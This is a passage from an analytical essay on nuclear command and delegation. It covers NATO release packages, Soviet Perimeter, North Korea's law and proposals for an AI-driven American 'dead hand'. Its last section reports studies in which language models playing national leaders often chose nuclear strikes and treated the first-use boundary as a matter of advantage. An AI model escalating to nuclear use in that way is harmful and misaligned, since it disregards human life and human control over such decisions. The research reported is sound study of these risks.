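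J. B. Carne, a RAND analyst, saw a different flaw when he observed the NATO exercise FALLEX 68. In *SACEUR's Selective Release Procedures and Nuclear Policy Decisions*, Carne (1968) argued that NATO had adapted its nuclear request procedure from the one for requesting artillery support. That procedure works for artillery because each headquarters only has to decide whether it can spare guns. For a nuclear request, each headquarters spent its time asking whether the local commander was as hard-pressed as he claimed. The president would then receive a strong case for a single nuclear option, based on one local battle.

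Carne instead wanted local commanders to send reports and alternatives, and higher headquarters to judge the whole situation. His criticism matters for the principle that a human leader must make the initial decision, because the president would have made it, but a corps staff would have decided what he was approving or rejecting. In the survey about Iran, the available options strongly affected whether people chose the bomb, and a president given a single package might be influenced just as easily.

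### What the commander could choose

A corps commander could not change the main limits of an approved package. If he wanted a different yield, area or time, he had to ask again. Sollinger complained that this forced the commander to predict the enemy's position a day in advance. If the battle changed completely twelve hours after the request, the commander had to start over.

The commander had a lot of freedom within the limits of an approved package. The US Army's *FM 101-31-1*, a nuclear planning manual from after the Army's 1982 change of doctrine, defined a package by the number and yield of its weapons, its purpose, its time and its area. Most packages had no fixed list of targets, because an army's targets move. After approval, the staff could adjust the plan to the battle without further authorisation, as long as they stayed within the package. In the manual, this was the most critical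 stage of planning. A corps commander could also delegate authority to use the weapons to his subordinates.

If national or theatre authorities had not set a limit on harm to civilians, a corps commander or someone above him normally set it. The usual standard accepted a 5% rate of injuries requiring hospital treatment among civilians at the edge of a populated area, but the commander could choose a different figure. Even the smallest battlefield nuclear weapons could kill people across more than a square kilometre. A president who released a package of these weapons would know how many there were and roughly where they would explode, but an officer would choose the exact places.

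This supports part of Chris McGuire's forecast that people would delegate decisions once nuclear weapons were in use. But release covered only the weapons in the approved package, so a second package would need its own release. Under the written rules, the details of each strike were delegated, but political leaders still decided whether to strike again.

The Army's rules for chemical weapons fit the forecast much better. Under the 1976 manual, only national leaders could decide to retaliate with lethal chemicals. Once chemical warfare had begun, authority to use them normally passed to divisions, and in some cases to brigades. Sollinger wanted a similar system for nuclear weapons, in which brigades would control some of them and leaders would approve a range of yields and a general area for days at a time.

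Sollinger also thought that leaders should ideally grant conditional release before a war started. Commanders could then change their plans to suit the battle and would wait only for approval to fire. Unlike Eisenhower's advance authority, this would have left the initial decision with political leaders, though they would have known less about the strike they were approving. Sollinger noted signs that Soviet front commanders might already have authority to release nuclear weapons if NATO took certain actions. He wanted to loosen the American rules to save time, but the same reason supports letting commanders make the first decision, so a government that delegates only later strikes needs another reason to reserve the first for its leader.

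The US Army no longer has nuclear artillery. Under its post-Cold War manual, *Nuclear Operations* (FM 100-30), the Army nominates targets and protects its troops. But the manual still allowed a theatre commander with the president's permission to use "preplanned" or "immediate" nuclear support. If the Pentagon gives tactical weapons a larger role, as it intends, it will again have to decide how much a president approves at once.

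### When communications fail

All these rules depend on leaders being able to reach their forces. In the early 1980s several scholars argued that leaders would soon lose contact with their forces in a nuclear war, and that control would pass down the chain of command regardless of the plan.

*Can nuclear war be controlled?* (1981), by the Australian strategist Desmond Ball, starts from the premise that a controlled nuclear war demands far more of a command system than simple retaliation does. To retaliate, a government needs to get one order through, but to fight a limited war, its leaders have to know what the enemy has hit, send detailed orders for weeks, and talk to the enemy about stopping. LIN (1983), a contributor to an online discussion list at MIT, posted a condensed version of Ball's paper in *long... paper on controlling nuclear war*.

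Ball identified weaknesses throughout the American command system. Ground command posts could not move, and they housed the only terminals of the hot line to Moscow. Airborne command posts were hard to hit, but they had to land eventually. Satellites depended on a few unprotected ground stations. Nuclear explosions could also black out long-range radio, and their electromagnetic pulse could burn out electronics over a wide area. In LIN's summary, an attack with only 2% of Soviet warheads could leave the United States unable to carry out a coordinated and measured response. Leaders who expected to lose control of their weapons would also be tempted to use them first.

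Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) examined the period before the first explosion. When forces go on alert, soldiers take weapons out of guarded storage and spread them among many units. Bracken saw the president less as the trigger than as a safety catch on many triggers. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that American analysts had counted missiles and neglected the network needed to control them. He argued that a fairly small attack on that network could do more damage than a large one on the missiles.

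The physicist Ashton Carter, who became US defence secretary thirty years later, agreed that many of these weaknesses were real but did not accept all of the conclusions. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, Carter (1985) pointed out that the United States would probably want to limit its reply only if the attack had been limited, in which case much of the command system would still work. Engineers could also add backup links and harden equipment, so that an enemy could never be sure of cutting communications. Ball himself did not claim that a few explosions would bring down the whole system.

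Carter did not think better equipment could make a nuclear war predictable. He drew a tree of eight steps by which both sides might stop after a limited Soviet attack and an American reply. Forces had to carry out their orders, but most of the steps did not depend on obedience. For example, sensor data on the attacks had to be accurate, and each side's leaders had to understand what the other meant. Carter arbitrarily assumed that each step had a 10% chance of going wrong, which made the chance that all eight went right 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

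The argument that control passes downward holds only if release comes before communications fail. Under NATO's rules, a commander who heard nothing had no permission to fire, and American bombers waiting in the air would turn back if no order came. An earlier break in communications would leave these forces unable to act lawfully. In the fictional war that opens Sollinger's study, Soviet explosions high above the battlefield cause such a break by destroying NATO's radios and computers. Political leaders hesitate, and by the time they might approve the requested packages, the enemy has moved.

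Control would pass downward mainly where officers already had permission to fire and the means to do it, such as those in a corps with a released package or commanders with advance authority. Coded locks could keep a unit from firing before release, but once the unit had the code, the lock could not restrict it to the approved area or time. American missile submarines had no such locks, so their crews could physically have fired without authorization.

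The system's quality is still disputed. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a newly released document on how US Strategic Command estimates the reliability of its weapons and command procedures. Hayes argues that these methods may give commanders false confidence that they could control nuclear operations while under nuclear attack.

### Twenty commanders

A simple calculation shows why delegation can be risky even when commanders are very reliable. Suppose that a president releases weapons to 20 commanders, and each has a 2% chance of exceeding his limits by firing outside the area, after the deadline or at a forbidden target. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 stay within the limits is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The chance that at least one exceeds them is therefore

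1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Nobody has the data to estimate the 2%, and a breach would not necessarily lead to disaster. If only one breach in ten made the enemy escalate, the chance of at least one such breach would be about 4%.

The commanders' mistakes would probably not be independent. They would all work from the same release message, and if it gave the wrong coordinates for a boundary, they might all cross it. Similarly, if every headquarters used the same program to work out which villages a weapon would harm, one error in it could mislead all of them. The table compares three cases in which each commander's own risk is about 2%.

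| Cause of the mistakes | Chance of at least one breach | Chance that all 20 exceed their limits |
|---|---|---|
| Each commander's own errors (2%) | 33% | Almost zero |
| A shared fault (1%) and each commander's own errors (1%) | 19% | 1% |
| A shared fault only (2%) | 2% | 2% |

On average there are about 0.4 breaches in each case. A shared fault makes any breach less likely, but if one happens, it happens everywhere. An enemy might overlook one stray explosion or accept an apology for it, but would see twenty as a deliberate decision to widen the war.

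War could also make every commander less reliable at once. If they all lost contact with their superiors and each one's risk of breaching the limits rose to 20%, the chance of at least one breach would be almost 99%. One breach could lead to others. If the enemy retaliated for a stray strike, neighbouring commanders might see only the retaliation and conclude that the limits no longer applied.

Software has one advantage over a general, since engineers can test it thousands of times. Tests might bring the risk for each weapon far below 2%. But they can only cover conditions that someone thought of, and an enemy who learned to deceive one copy of the program could deceive them all.

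### One approval for many weapons

On ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi imagined a president who approves "option 1A" and leaves autonomous weapons to find and hit the targets. This is a NATO-style package without the corps commander and his staff. Those officers could make mistakes, but before firing they could also notice and report that refugees had filled a road or that the enemy had begun to retreat.

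In Vaddi's example, the president wants to destroy China's nuclear forces, some of which are on mobile launchers. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons for a single launcher if the first missed or if nobody could be sure of the result. With 30 launchers, the approved option could mean anything from 30 to 90 nuclear explosions. NATO's packages fixed the number of weapons in advance, but here the number would depend on the results of strikes made after the president's decision, unless he had set a maximum.

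A weapon with this kind of autonomy searches for its own target, so people leave part of the decision to it. This is different from being unable to stop a weapon in flight. A crew cannot recall an ordinary ballistic missile, but people chose its target before launch.

McGuire favoured a bright line against fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems, but it would be hard to draw. He called the whole subject "murky" and saw no clear place for a line beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia's Poseidon, the one system he gave as a present concern, illustrates the difficulty.

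Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone, about 20 metres long, that can carry a nuclear warhead. According to The War Zone's *Russia's New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (2025), Vladimir Putin said that Russia had successfully launched one from a submarine and started its reactor on 28 October 2025. Analysts expect the submarine *Khabarovsk* to carry six Poseidons. It was on its first sea trials in August 2026, according to Russian military bloggers cited in The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026).

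Army Recognition's *Russia may begin first sea trials of Khabarovsk nuclear submarine in 2026* describes the Poseidon drone, which operates independently after launch and has a reported speed of 60 to 70 knots, a depth of up to 1,000 metres and a yield of up to two megatons. At that speed, it would take about two days to travel 6,000 kilometres. A war could begin and end in that time, and it would be hard to recall the drone. Carter explained, in discussing submarines, that most radio waves do not penetrate seawater. The very low frequencies that navies normally use reach an antenna only if it is near the surface. Extremely low frequencies go much deeper but carry only a few bits a minute. That might be enough for a simple signal to stop, but it is not publicly known whether Poseidon can receive one.

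None of these reports indicates that Poseidon chooses its own target. If the crew sets its course for a particular port, people have chosen the target and the drone only navigates. In that case, a ban on weapons that select nuclear targets would not cover Poseidon, but a ban on uncrewed weapons that travel for days without contact would. McGuire's line would therefore need to specify whether it concerns the choice of target, the ability to recall the weapon, or both. No existing arms control treaty explicitly covers underwater drones of this kind, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia launches Khabarovsk nuclear submarine designed to deploy nuclear-capable Poseidon drones*.

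### What the leader is approving

One could object that there is little point in requiring a human to make the first decision if officers or machines will make most of the later ones. A president who approves the first ten weapons would then take responsibility for a war he does not control.

But a lack of control later makes the first decision more important. Before first use, a president can avoid all the risks of delegation by saying no. Once he has released weapons to 20 commanders, he can't be sure of stopping them all, and in the example he has accepted a one-in-three chance that at least one goes too far. This is a good reason to reserve the first decision for someone who can weigh the whole war. It doesn't justify careless delegation afterwards, since a leader who can still control the second strike has the same reason to keep that control.

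The argument works only if the leader understands what he is approving. A president who hears "ten low-yield weapons against tanks" may picture ten particular explosions. Under NATO's procedures, he would have been approving limits and trusting officers to choose the targets within them, in a battle that would have changed by the time anyone fired. An honest briefing would include the worst result the limits allow, the chance that someone exceeds them and, for option 1A, the largest number of weapons that could explode. Some presidents who would have accepted a package described as a limited strike would probably refuse it after such a briefing.

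NATO's packages had a deadline, so a commander who lost contact with his superiors was no longer allowed to fire after it passed. If permission instead lasted until someone cancelled it, a broken radio link would leave it in force. An autonomous weapon could also have a deadline, but its designers would have to build it in, and a president would need to know whether they had before approving the strike.

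## Perimeter and the automation of retaliation

Under NATO's rules, a corps had no permission to fire if political leaders died before approving its request. The Soviet Union had the same problem on a far larger scale. An attack on Moscow could kill everyone entitled to order retaliation, and since the Cuban missile crisis Soviet leaders had been determined not to share that power with their generals. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began designing a system that could send the launch order after the leaders were dead. They named it Perimeter, though many people know it as Dead Hand.

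Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel and communications specialist in the Soviet rocket forces who helped perfect it. In the early 1990s he cautiously shared details with Bruce Blair, the former American missile launch officer, who made them public. Yarynich also talked to the American journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race. Hoffman wrote in an obituary of Yarynich, printed by West Hawaii Today (2012), that Perimeter began combat duty in 1985.

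### From the war room to the missiles

The general staff, the highest Soviet military body, had to switch Perimeter on, which it would do only in a crisis. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), which drew on interviews with people who had designed and operated the system, the general staff did this by sending a message to a special radio station, probably in a bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and without it the station could not order a launch.

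Once the system was active, its sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, and other equipment checked whether the station could still reach the leadership. If a weapon had exploded and the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead. Authority to launch then passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, according to the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz in *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

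Hoffman described the officers' role in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). A handful of them sat in spherical concrete bunkers deep underground with a checklist of three conditions: the leadership had activated the system, contact with the leadership had been lost, and nuclear weapons had exploded. If all three were true, the officers were to launch the command rockets.

These rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They stood in silos or on mobile launchers up to 600 miles from the radio station. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they would pass over the Soviet missile fields and broadcast the order to fire. According to Blair, the missiles, including those carried on trucks, would then launch without any action by their crews.

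The Soviet military tested the whole chain on 13 November 1984. A command rocket relayed the launch order to an ordinary long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo 40 minutes after the rocket's launch and flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both missiles but noticed nothing unusual.

### Whether people or sensors made the decision

Accounts differ on how much Perimeter left to its officers. Blair says the small team at the radio station only carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest of the system was "totally automated". Hoffman thinks the officers had a real decision to make. He says Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but dropped it as too risky.

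In the early 1990s, the Pentagon contractor BDM interviewed former Soviet officials about automating retaliation. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told John Hines in 1993 that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger, with sensors that would launch the command rockets by themselves. The director of his institute and the Communist Party official in charge of the arms industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. According to the interview summary in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

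General Andrian Danilevich also said that the military had explored such a system and stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. But Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that several other interviewees said the automatic trigger had been deployed, to be activated only in a crisis. Oddly, Korobushin, the general who had supposedly advised against Dead Hand, was the first to tell Hines that it existed.

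Some of the confusion probably comes from the name. One witness may have used "Dead Hand" for the command rockets, which did exist, and another for the trigger that would have fired them without human action. Surikov is a fairly good witness against the automatic trigger, since a designer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own work. Blair and Hoffman both relied on Yarynich, so they may differ only in emphasis. People probably stayed in the system and the fully automatic trigger probably never went on duty, but this conclusion rests on a few men's memories.

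Even if people stayed in the system, their choice was narrow. Stanislav Petrov could doubt his computer in 1983 because he had colleagues to ask and superiors to telephone. Perimeter's officers would have been cut off from their superiors, since losing contact was one of the conditions for firing. They could check that the three conditions were met, or refuse to act, but they had little other information to judge by.

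Russia says little about Perimeter's present state. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system still existed and was on "combat duty", and in 2018 a former commander said it had "even been improved" (Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*). Neither statement shows how much of the system is now automatic.

### A reply that no leader orders

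Perimeter is a difficult case for the rule that a human must make the initial decision. It is meant to act only after an enemy has used nuclear weapons, so the rule does not seem to apply. But the launch would also be the Soviet Union's first nuclear order of the war, and it would fire thousands of warheads. The leaders' only part would have been to switch the system on, perhaps days earlier, before they knew whether an attack would come, how large it would be or who would launch it.

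Pranay Vaddi's argument that nuclear use is a political decision also applies here. A living leader might answer one explosion with one weapon, or offer a ceasefire. In the Taiwan war games, some China teams did well after heavy American nuclear strikes by keeping missiles in reserve and using them as leverage in negotiations. Perimeter would fire the reserve at once, so that leverage would be gone, and no leader would be left to negotiate.

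If the system fired by mistake, the Soviet Union would be the first to use nuclear weapons. The decision would have depended partly on the general staff's activating message, partly on the officers with the checklist and partly on the sensors, but neither the staff nor the officers would have intended to start a nuclear war.

### Time to wait

The best argument for Perimeter is that it could make a mistaken launch less likely. As with Eisenhower's advance orders, a leader who fears dying before he can give an order no longer has to fire at the first alarm, provided he trusts the system. He can switch Perimeter on and wait to see whether anything explodes. The false alarm in 1983 would not have triggered it, because no bomb exploded on Soviet soil.

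Soviet leaders badly needed such reassurance. Surikov told Hines that well-informed officials did not believe their forces could survive an attack and retaliate effectively, so their basic plan was to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. The leaders did not want to face that choice. Burr and Savranskaya cite a general who was present at a 1972 exercise, where Leonid Brezhnev was briefed on an American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When Brezhnev was then asked to push a button, he "trembled" and wanted to know whether it was "definitely an exercise".

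However, the Soviet military does not seem to have used the extra time Perimeter offered. Burr and Savranskaya report that the high command emphasized launch on warning more as its warning systems improved. In 1993, eight years after Perimeter went on duty, Blair found that Russia still kept thousands of warheads ready for immediate launch.

Secrecy made Perimeter less useful as a deterrent, just as it had made Eisenhower's orders less useful. Yarynich told Hoffman that hiding the system was "utter stupidity". Even in secret, Perimeter could still let Soviet leaders wait before retaliating, because only they had to trust it.

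### A launch nobody can take back

The main argument against Perimeter is that nobody could undo a false trigger. Once the command rockets began broadcasting, their signal would launch the missiles directly, so the crews could not prevent a launch by refusing to turn their keys. Blair thought it impossible to know how likely an accidental launch was, but he was sure the risk would rise in a crisis.

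Requiring several conditions at once makes it much less likely that the system will be triggered by mistake, if the conditions fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that during a month-long crisis there is a 1 in 20 chance that the bunker wrongly loses contact with Moscow, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors wrongly report a nuclear attack. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both happen that month is 1 in 20,000. But a single accident, such as a Soviet warhead exploding by mistake near Moscow, could both cut communications and set off the sensors. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 2,000, it would be ten times as likely to trigger the system as two separate failures.

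An explosion also doesn't show who caused it. Unlike the 1959 orders to the US Strategic Air Command, Perimeter's known conditions do not require anyone to identify the attacker. If China had bombed Moscow, the same sensors would have reacted, and the missiles would have flown to their preassigned targets.

### Britain's letters and North Korea's law

Britain prepares for the death of its leaders without automation. Each new prime minister handwrites identical "letters of last resort" to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister's choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy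 the letters unread.

As with Perimeter, a British prime minister decides about retaliation in advance, but the prime minister can tell the submarine commander not to retaliate, and no enemy can know which order was given. The commander can also spend days listening for signs of life from Britain, reportedly including whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air, because an enemy is unlikely to find the submarine soon. An officer in Perimeter's bunker would have much less time, because the Soviet Union relied more on land-based missiles, which an attack could destroy within minutes.

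Under a North Korean law of 8 September 2022, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* explains this clause as an attempt to deter a strike on Kim Jong Un, which South Korea and the United States have simulated in exercises.

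Retaliation could be "automatic" without a machine making the decision. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) notes that the same law gives Kim a command organisation to assist him "in the whole course" from decision to execution, which implies that people remain involved. It considers the most likely arrangement to be an order prepared beforehand to fire the available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets. Officers would send the order without review by surviving officials.

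Kim's other options would all weaken his hold on power. Naming a successor to take over the nuclear forces would create a rival. Giving his generals advance authority would require him to trust them, and 38 North points out that he has replaced senior officers far more often than his father or grandfather did. A prepared order lets him threaten revenge without sharing power while he is alive.

The law differs from Perimeter in that its clause, as 38 North quotes it, requires only "an attack by hostile forces", not a nuclear one. South Korea's plan for striking North Korea's missiles and leaders, known as Kill Chain, uses conventional weapons. If South Korea carried it out and North Korea's prepared order went through, North Korea would be the first to use nuclear weapons, and Kim might already be dead.

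### The proposal for an American dead hand

The American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States should consider a system of its own because new weapons are shrinking the time a president has to respond. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They discuss three other options: building forces that can survive a first strike, striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming, and putting the same time pressure on the enemy. Their fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack and respond with a strike the president had approved beforehand.

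Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) described in more detail how such a system might work. After an election, the new president would go through attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president which of these responses fitted it best. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy he had done so.

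The proposal has an advantage over the present procedure. A president now has under ten minutes to make a choice he has probably never practised, and he would think more clearly in peacetime. But he could get most of that benefit without giving up the final decision, either by taking part in exercises, which Lowther and McGiffin also recommend, or by using only the manual mode.

The automatic mode would also lack Perimeter's most valuable safeguard, which is that it waits for nuclear explosions. The American system would act on signs of incoming weapons, the kind of evidence that was wrong in 1983. To prevent errors, Lowther and McGiffin would have several algorithms of different designs assess the data, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed. Three algorithms that each made a certain mistake once in 100 cases would all make it together once in a million, but only if their errors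 were independent. False data like the training tape of 1979 would probably cause all three to make the same mistake, and their agreement would then remove the human check when it was most needed. A reply to Lowther and McGiffin in War on the Rocks called an autonomous system "a recipe for disaster".

Chris McGuire has a different objection, though he did not name Lowther and McGiffin. He told ChinaTalk that Russia automated its system because its leaders "don't trust their people to use the weapon", not because automation gives a great strategic advantage. The United States trusts its officers to carry out an order, so it would gain little from automation, although McGuire thought an automated system might suit Russia better.

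McGuire's explanation fits some of the evidence. Perimeter's signal does bypass the missile crews, and Kim has chosen a prepared order partly because he doubts his generals. But fear of a strike on the leadership mattered too. A government with this fear can give its officers advance authority, as Eisenhower did, if it trusts them. If it doesn't, a machine is one of the few options left. McGuire's answer is weaker against Lowther and McGiffin's main worry, which is about time. Loyal officers are no help if the president dies before deciding and no successor can reach them. Submarines that survive the attack would help, because they give a successor time to take over.

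### Using a machine to make a threat believable

Perimeter, North Korea's law and the American proposal are all meant to deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a government could also use automation to get away with an attack of its own. The government might invade a neighbour and announce that a computer would launch nuclear weapons if anyone interfered.

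The reasoning comes from Thomas Schelling. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window may win, because the other driver can see that he can no longer swerve. Other ways to raise the risk still leave a person with the last choice. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their study, recalls Schelling's example of two climbers tied together. One can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, but he would still have to choose to jump. A computer would not take into account that a launch would be suicidal unless someone had programmed it to.

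Some invented numbers show why a leader might be tempted to automate retaliation. Suppose that NATO governments put the harm from a Russian nuclear strike at 100 and the loss of Estonia at 10. They should back down if they think the chance of a strike is above 10%. They will therefore fight if they believe Vladimir Putin is only 5% likely to carry out his threat, but give way if they believe a computer is 90% likely to do so. Russia would then keep Estonia without firing a nuclear weapon.

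### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain, in a study that the journal *International Organization* published online in January 2026. Participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system was on.

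The participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

| Participants | Estimated chance of a Russian strike | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
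| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower with automation |

In the first survey, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the human one. Participants in that survey read that a computer would make the final decision. The later surveys omitted this statement because a person might be able to override a real system. The omission made the two threats less distinct and may be why the effect on public support was weaker in the second survey.

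The result for members of parliament is the most interesting, because they are the closest to people who might make such a decision. Puzzlingly, they were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not think it more likely to end in a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine that nobody could reason with, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The members may also have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters. With 117 people, chance could explain some of the pattern. The members also read both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

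In these surveys, the automated threat did not make the public significantly more hostile to Russia or more supportive of military spending than the human threat did. The public thought an accidental launch was more likely with the automated threat, by about 13 points in the first survey, but the members of parliament did not. This could make an automated threat more effective, because people who fear an accident have another reason to give way.

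### Why first use is the greater temptation

The threat in this experiment goes well beyond what Perimeter was built to do. NATO would have used only conventional weapons, so the Russian computer would carry out the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A government gains more from automating this kind of threat than from automating retaliation, because automation adds more credibility to threats that people doubt. Most people already believe that a country will answer a nuclear attack if it can, but they find it much harder to believe that a leader would start a nuclear war over Estonia.

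McGuire's view that automation adds much risk for little benefit fits a country that wants to keep what it has, but a country that wants to take something benefits from the added risk because it frightens the other side.

The gamble looks much worse if the other side might not give way. In the invented example, suppose Russia also valued Estonia at 10 and put the harm of a nuclear war at 100. Switching on the computer would then be worthwhile only if the chance of NATO crossing the line anyway was below 10%. In the first survey, between 42% and 47% of the public supported crossing it, whichever kind of threat they had read about. This suggests Russia could not count on NATO backing down, although public support is not the same as the chance that governments would act. NATO might also cross the line by accident, or the sensors might mistake an ordinary patrol for an attack. These sensors would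 detect aircraft every day, while Perimeter's are designed to detect something that has never happened.

A leader would also have to convince the enemy that the machine was in charge. Participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed this, but a real government would have to judge a claim about software it could not inspect. If that government saw an even chance that the system was on, the 12-point gain in credibility might shrink to about 6. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could demonstrate the system or publicly stake his reputation on it. The leader would also be tempted to keep a hidden override, which would protect him from accidents but weaken the threat if anyone suspected it.

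There is some historical reason to think that leaders would hesitate to adopt an automatic trigger. If Surikov's account is right, Akhromeev turned down one that had been designed and approved, even though it had a much better justification than seizing a neighbour's territory. Leaders who have spent their careers gaining control over nuclear weapons may not want to hand it to a computer. But the system Akhromeev rejected was secret, and his country was not trying to win a crisis by frightening others with it. A leader who was losing a war might see the matter differently.

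An automated threat could also lead other countries to automate their retaliation. If Russia's threat covered American territory and the United States had set Lowther and McGiffin's system to automatic, one false detection of NATO aircraft could lead both countries to launch nuclear weapons without any further human decision.

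## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Perimeter acts on fixed conditions, and so did the computer in the Estonia experiment. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can respond to situations nobody planned for, so it could make the sort of decision that Chris McGuire expected people to delegate once a nuclear war had begun. Since 2024 researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries, or asked them for advice, and counted how often they chose nuclear weapons. The results range from almost never to almost always, even for the same model.

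*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the earliest studies, both from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

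### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a much longer test. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

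On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. Payne gave each option a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the models saw only descriptions in words. Nuclear warnings began at 125, and nuclear use against the enemy began at 450, with a tactical strike on a military target.

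The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a side won the game if its lead grew large enough. Threats against cities counted for much less in the scoring until one side had crossed the 450 line. No victory condition depended on how many people died.

Payne also added accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

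### Checking the 95% figure

Claude crossed the 450 line in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne is inconsistent about the tournament's best-known figure, 95%. He writes in one passage that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and in a later one that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), has the same inconsistency, because it also quotes Payne applying the number to tactical use.

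The rates for each model allow a partial check. Each model played 14 of the 42 sides in the 21 games, counting both sides of its game against itself. Only one side never made a nuclear signal, so both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%.

The rates give only a range for the share of games with tactical use. They imply that 32 sides used tactical nuclear weapons and ten did not. Two of those ten were in the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, so at most 20 games included tactical use. If the other eight played each other, the number would be only 16, or 76%. The 95% figure is therefore possible, but it is the highest that these rates allow.

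Even this range may be too high, because Payne's count of crossings includes everything above 450, and two of those rungs are only threats to attack cities. The count also includes moves that the accident rule had pushed upwards. Still, nuclear use was clearly common. In the Taiwan war games, human specialists struck a target with nuclear weapons in eight of 15 runs, though in a very different scenario.

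### A line the models recognised and crossed

According to Payne, all three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear fighting as different in kind. In one game, Claude justified a move as a way to shock the enemy "before nuclear thresholds are crossed". But the models usually discussed taking that step in terms of advantage. In the essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that the moral boundary at first use "simply wasn't there".

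These observations are compatible, because a player can recognise a line without thinking it wrong to cross. Eisenhower and Dulles similarly recognised the "tabu" but hoped to destroy it. In Schelling's theory, players only have to recognise the line and believe that no other stopping place would be as clear. The models seem to have treated the boundary between battlefield strikes and all-out nuclear war as another clear stopping place. GPT-5.2 in particular described its strikes as limited to military targets.

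The models mostly stayed within that higher limit. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario whose prompt included a warning that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". In the other two games, GPT-5.2 reached it through the accident rule, after choosing a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other.

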